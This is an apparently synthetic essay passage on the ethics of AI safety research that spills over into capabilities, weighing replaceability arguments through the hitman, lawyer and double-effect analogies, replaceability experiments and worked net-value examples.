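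MacAskill and Mogensen mainly argue that a special duty not to harm leads to absurd results. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, which changes when some of them conceive and therefore which children are born. Some of those children's descendants will cause fatal accidents, and others will prevent them. If the deaths counted for more than the lives saved, you should never leave the house. They think the best way to avoid this conclusion is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future, while Unruh defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm against this kind of objection. A research spillover with obvious commercial uses is much easier to foresee than these accidents, so someone could ignore the accidents and still count the spillover. But a researcher who counted every remote harm in full and discounted every benefit would never publish anything.

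### The consequentialist reply

A consequentialist can condemn the shooting and still discount harms that would have happened anyway. You could rarely be certain that the hitman would fire and hit, so the victim's death is less replaceable than the example suggests. Todd added that doing harm can damage your character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same. The hitman would not have caused those effects, so they count in full. Likewise, if one safety team's release of a risky method makes other teams more willing to release theirs, that part of the harm may not be replaceable even if the method is.

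Non-consequentialists also make exceptions for harm that would have happened anyway. MacAskill discusses another of Bernard Williams's examples, in which Jim can save 19 people by killing one person who would otherwise have died too. Williams used the case to criticise utilitarianism, but he supposed that the utilitarian was "probably right in this case". Jim's act leaves nobody worse off and 19 people much better off. MacAskill thinks Sophie's petrochemical job is similar. He argues that the people whom climate change threatens would ask her to take it if they were well informed.

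Jim and the arms trader would both cause harm that was going to happen anyway. But Jim saves 19 people whom nobody else would save, while the trader only makes money. The exception therefore depends on a benefit that others would not have supplied. A safety researcher's position is like Jim's if r_B is low and becomes more like the trader's as r_B rises.

It also matters who suffers the harm. If taking a job changes who gets hurt, as with MacAskill's wheat trader, the benefit has to be much larger than the harm. As he points out, it doesn't seem right to bomb a factory and foreseeably kill 100 civilians to save 101 others.

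An AI catastrophe could kill almost anyone, so a spillover mostly endangers the same people the research protects. If a project lowers everyone's risk by more than its spillover raises it, everyone is safer. The researcher then resembles a surgeon who exposes a patient to a small risk to remove a larger one, and few people have grounds to complain that the researcher has breached the duty not to harm. However, a surgeon would ask the patient first, and nobody has asked the public about spillovers. Some people may also lose more than they gain, such as a translator who loses work to AI a year sooner.

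### The replaceable lawyer

Defence lawyers are a closer analogy to ordinary researchers than the hitman is, because their work does some good. Talbot (2017), in *Replaceable Lawyers and Guilty Defendants*, argues that it is wrong for lawyers to defend people who should be punished if they should expect that someone no less capable would otherwise take the case. He grants that the client's right to a defence may outweigh any rights the defence infringes, and that defending may do more good than harm. But he argues that the expectation of such a replacement greatly weakens the reasons for taking the case and affects the reasons against it much less.

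If two equally good lawyers are available to a guilty client, the client will get a proper defence whether or not the first lawyer accepts, so the client's right to one gives that lawyer hardly any reason to accept. But by accepting, the first lawyer would personally help a guilty person escape punishment. If the first lawyer refuses for this reason and nobody else is available, the second is no longer replaceable and has a strong reason to accept. So Talbot's argument doesn't leave clients without lawyers, as long as the last lawyer knows that nobody else is available.

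If a method has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 4, both nine tenths replaceable, Talbot's reasoning implies that the researcher should leave it to somebody else. A consequentialist would answer that if the defence is wrong only because a guilty person may go free, that person is just as likely to go free if the second lawyer takes the case. Talbot says that the asymmetry holds whatever the reasons on each side are, but someone who already thinks that taking part in a bad outcome is wrong in itself will find it much easier to accept.

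The comparison is also imperfect because the second lawyer gives the client an equally good defence at the same trial. But a company that rediscovers a safety method may do so a year later and leave out the safeguards. If so, the reasons for doing the research are much stronger than the first lawyer's reasons for taking the case.

### Intended and foreseen effects

A safety researcher might say that the spillover was only a side effect, whereas a capabilities researcher sets out to make AI more capable. The doctrine of double effect makes this kind of difference morally important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who thought you may kill an attacker if you intend only to save your own life and use no more force than necessary. A traditional Catholic version permits an act with a good and a bad effect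 on four conditions:

- The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The person doesn't want the bad effect, and would avoid it if the good effect were possible without it.
- The bad effect isn't the means of producing the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

The usual illustration is a pair of bombers who kill the same number of civilians. One aims at a military target and foresees the deaths, while the other kills civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. Many people think only the first may be acting permissibly.

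The doctrine separates safety researchers from capabilities researchers less clearly than it seems to. The harm is that dangerous AI arrives before people are ready for it, and hardly any capabilities researcher wants that. They want better products or new medicines, so the danger is a side effect for them too. If greater capability itself counted as the bad effect, the doctrine would forbid some safety research, because the Redwood team deliberately makes models better at conceptual reasoning as a means to safety.

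People may also call an effect intentional because they disapprove of it. According to the encyclopedia, Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they think it was bad. Someone who admires safety research may therefore call its spillovers side effects, but call the same advance deliberate when a company makes it.

The verdict depends mostly on the fourth condition, proportionality. On one Catholic account, judging proportionality includes asking how far the bad effect depends on the act, so replaceability can count. A spillover depends less on a researcher if others would soon have caused it, but a benefit that others would soon have produced can't compensate for much harm. Judging proportionality this way means comparing (1 − r_B)B with (1 − r_H)H, as in the net-value formula, and gives no reason to discount the harm more.

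Plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to minimise the harm they foresee. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that they must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to do so. A safety team might have to withhold the details that would help companies most, even if this slows other safety teams. It might also have to wait for a company's version of a method and study that instead. A researcher who makes no effort to limit a spillover because it would have happened anyway has not met this requirement.

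Good intentions alone never justify an act. A doctor can't treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine just because she means only to relieve pain. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, think that intentions don't determine whether an act is permissible, though they can show what was wrong with a person's reasoning. This seems the better view of spillovers, because dangerous AI threatens people just as much whatever the researcher intended. A safety researcher who regrets a spillover may deserve less blame than an engineer who doesn't care, but if the expected harm outweighed the benefit, neither should have done the work.

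### How people judge replaceable contributions

Psychologists have tested whether people give less credit to contributors who were easy to replace. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, described a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship. If any of the three had been unavailable, another villager with the same trade might have stepped in. Participants rated each one's responsibility for the finished ship from 0 to 100.

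Wu and Gerstenberg's model predicts that responsibility falls as the chance of a successful replacement rises. If p₁ to pₙ are the chances that each possible replacement would have stepped in, then

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If three possible replacements are each 75% likely to help, replaceability (the chance that at least one of them would) is 98%, but it falls to 58% if each is only 25% likely to help.

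Three experiments each had 100 participants, half judging people and half judging gears in a machine. In the first, ratings fell as the number of possible replacements rose from none to three, and the first replacement made the most difference. The second also varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson with four readily available replacements got an average rating of 63.3, compared with 69.5 for one whose four replacements were all busy. The third also varied how busy the contributors themselves had been, and replaceability again lowered the ratings.

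The effect was much smaller than the replaceability argument implies. When someone else would certainly have done the same work, a person's counterfactual impact is zero. But in the model fitted to the first experiment, a craftsperson's rating falls only from about 88 to about 60 as replaceability goes from zero to one, and in the second it falls from about 77 to 64. Some participants ignored replacements. In the second experiment, a model based only on what each person or gear had contributed best explained the answers of 33 of the 100 participants.

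These experiments can't show whether people discount harms and benefits equally, because the ship or machine was always a success. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to reduce blame for bad outcomes too. They cite a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, in which more people were willing to kill a mouse for money when trading in a market, where someone else might make the deal if they refused. But they also cite evidence that people's judgements of blame tend to be more extreme than those of praise. Researchers could compare the two directly by running the same experiment with a ship built for a raid.

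Even then, they would learn only how people judge responsibility, not how people should judge it. Wu and Gerstenberg measured causal responsibility, which is why participants could rate how responsible a gear was. If most people blamed a researcher less for a replaceable spillover, they might be making the mistake Todd warned about.

### A stricter standard of proof

Conjecture wants people to treat arguments for advancing AI capabilities the way they treat arguments for theft. Most people accept that stealing is sometimes necessary, but they want much better evidence than usual before agreeing that it is. Conjecture argues for the same standard here because capabilities work is rewarded and any group can go ahead with it alone.

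When several groups can each act alone, the chance that at least one makes a harmful mistake can be much higher than any single group's chance. Suppose ten groups could each release a method that does slightly more harm than good, and each has a 20% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A standard strict enough to reduce each group's chance of error to 2% would lower this to 18%.

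A strict standard also leads groups to reject good methods. But if ten groups could each release a good method, and each has only a 20% chance of approving it, there is again an 89% chance that at least one will. If only one group could develop the method, the chance is just 20%. So the stricter standard is much less likely to keep a good method from being released when the work is replaceable. A researcher who argues that many others would soon have found a method therefore has little basis for objecting that the standard will deprive the world of it. In practice, groups that read the same arguments will often make the same mistakes, so the chance that at least one group releases a harmful method, and the chance that at least one releases a good method, are both smaller than these figures suggest.

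The financial incentive is a reason to check the argument more carefully, because an interested person may have estimated r_H too high, but it isn't evidence that the argument is false or that r_H is low. A team could allow for this by using the least favourable figures it finds plausible. Suppose a project has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 12, and the team thinks r_B is between 0.3 and 0.6 and r_H between 0.7 and 0.95. The worst combination, r_B = 0.6 and r_H = 0.7, still gives 4 − 3.6 = +0.4, so the project passes. This test is demanding, but more practical than requiring an overwhelming case.

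### Researchers who judge their own benefits

Safety researchers also have salaries, publications and reputations that depend on people valuing their work, and some own shares in AI companies. Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to the AI company Anthropic in 2025. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, which discusses the move, one person wanted him not to take equity, because it might become important for him to visibly have as few conflicts of interest as possible. Someone also pointed out that a warning about danger can be more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interests. By the same reasoning, a shareholder's assurance that a profitable spillover does no harm is less credible.

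The temptation affects both replacement shares. On the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, a critic of MacAskill's advice observed that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while the harm feels less personal because they share responsibility for it with others. A safety researcher who feels this way will estimate r_B too low and r_H too high. Suppose a team puts r_B at 0.5 and r_H at 0.9 for a project with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 12. The net value is then +3.8. If both estimates are wrong by 0.2 in the team's favour, the true shares are both 0.7 and the net value is −0.6.

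So Conjecture's suspicion of arguments for acceleration should also apply to safety researchers' estimates of how much good their own work does, even when that work has no spillover. Capabilities work brings much larger financial rewards, but a researcher doesn't need a large reward to believe that nobody else could have done the work.

Wu and Gerstenberg review earlier studies in which people overestimated their own part in a joint effort, but gave others more credit when prompted to think about each person's contribution separately. A safety team could apply the same remedy by naming the other groups that might have produced the benefit, and asking them what they were working on, before claiming that only the spillover was replaceable.
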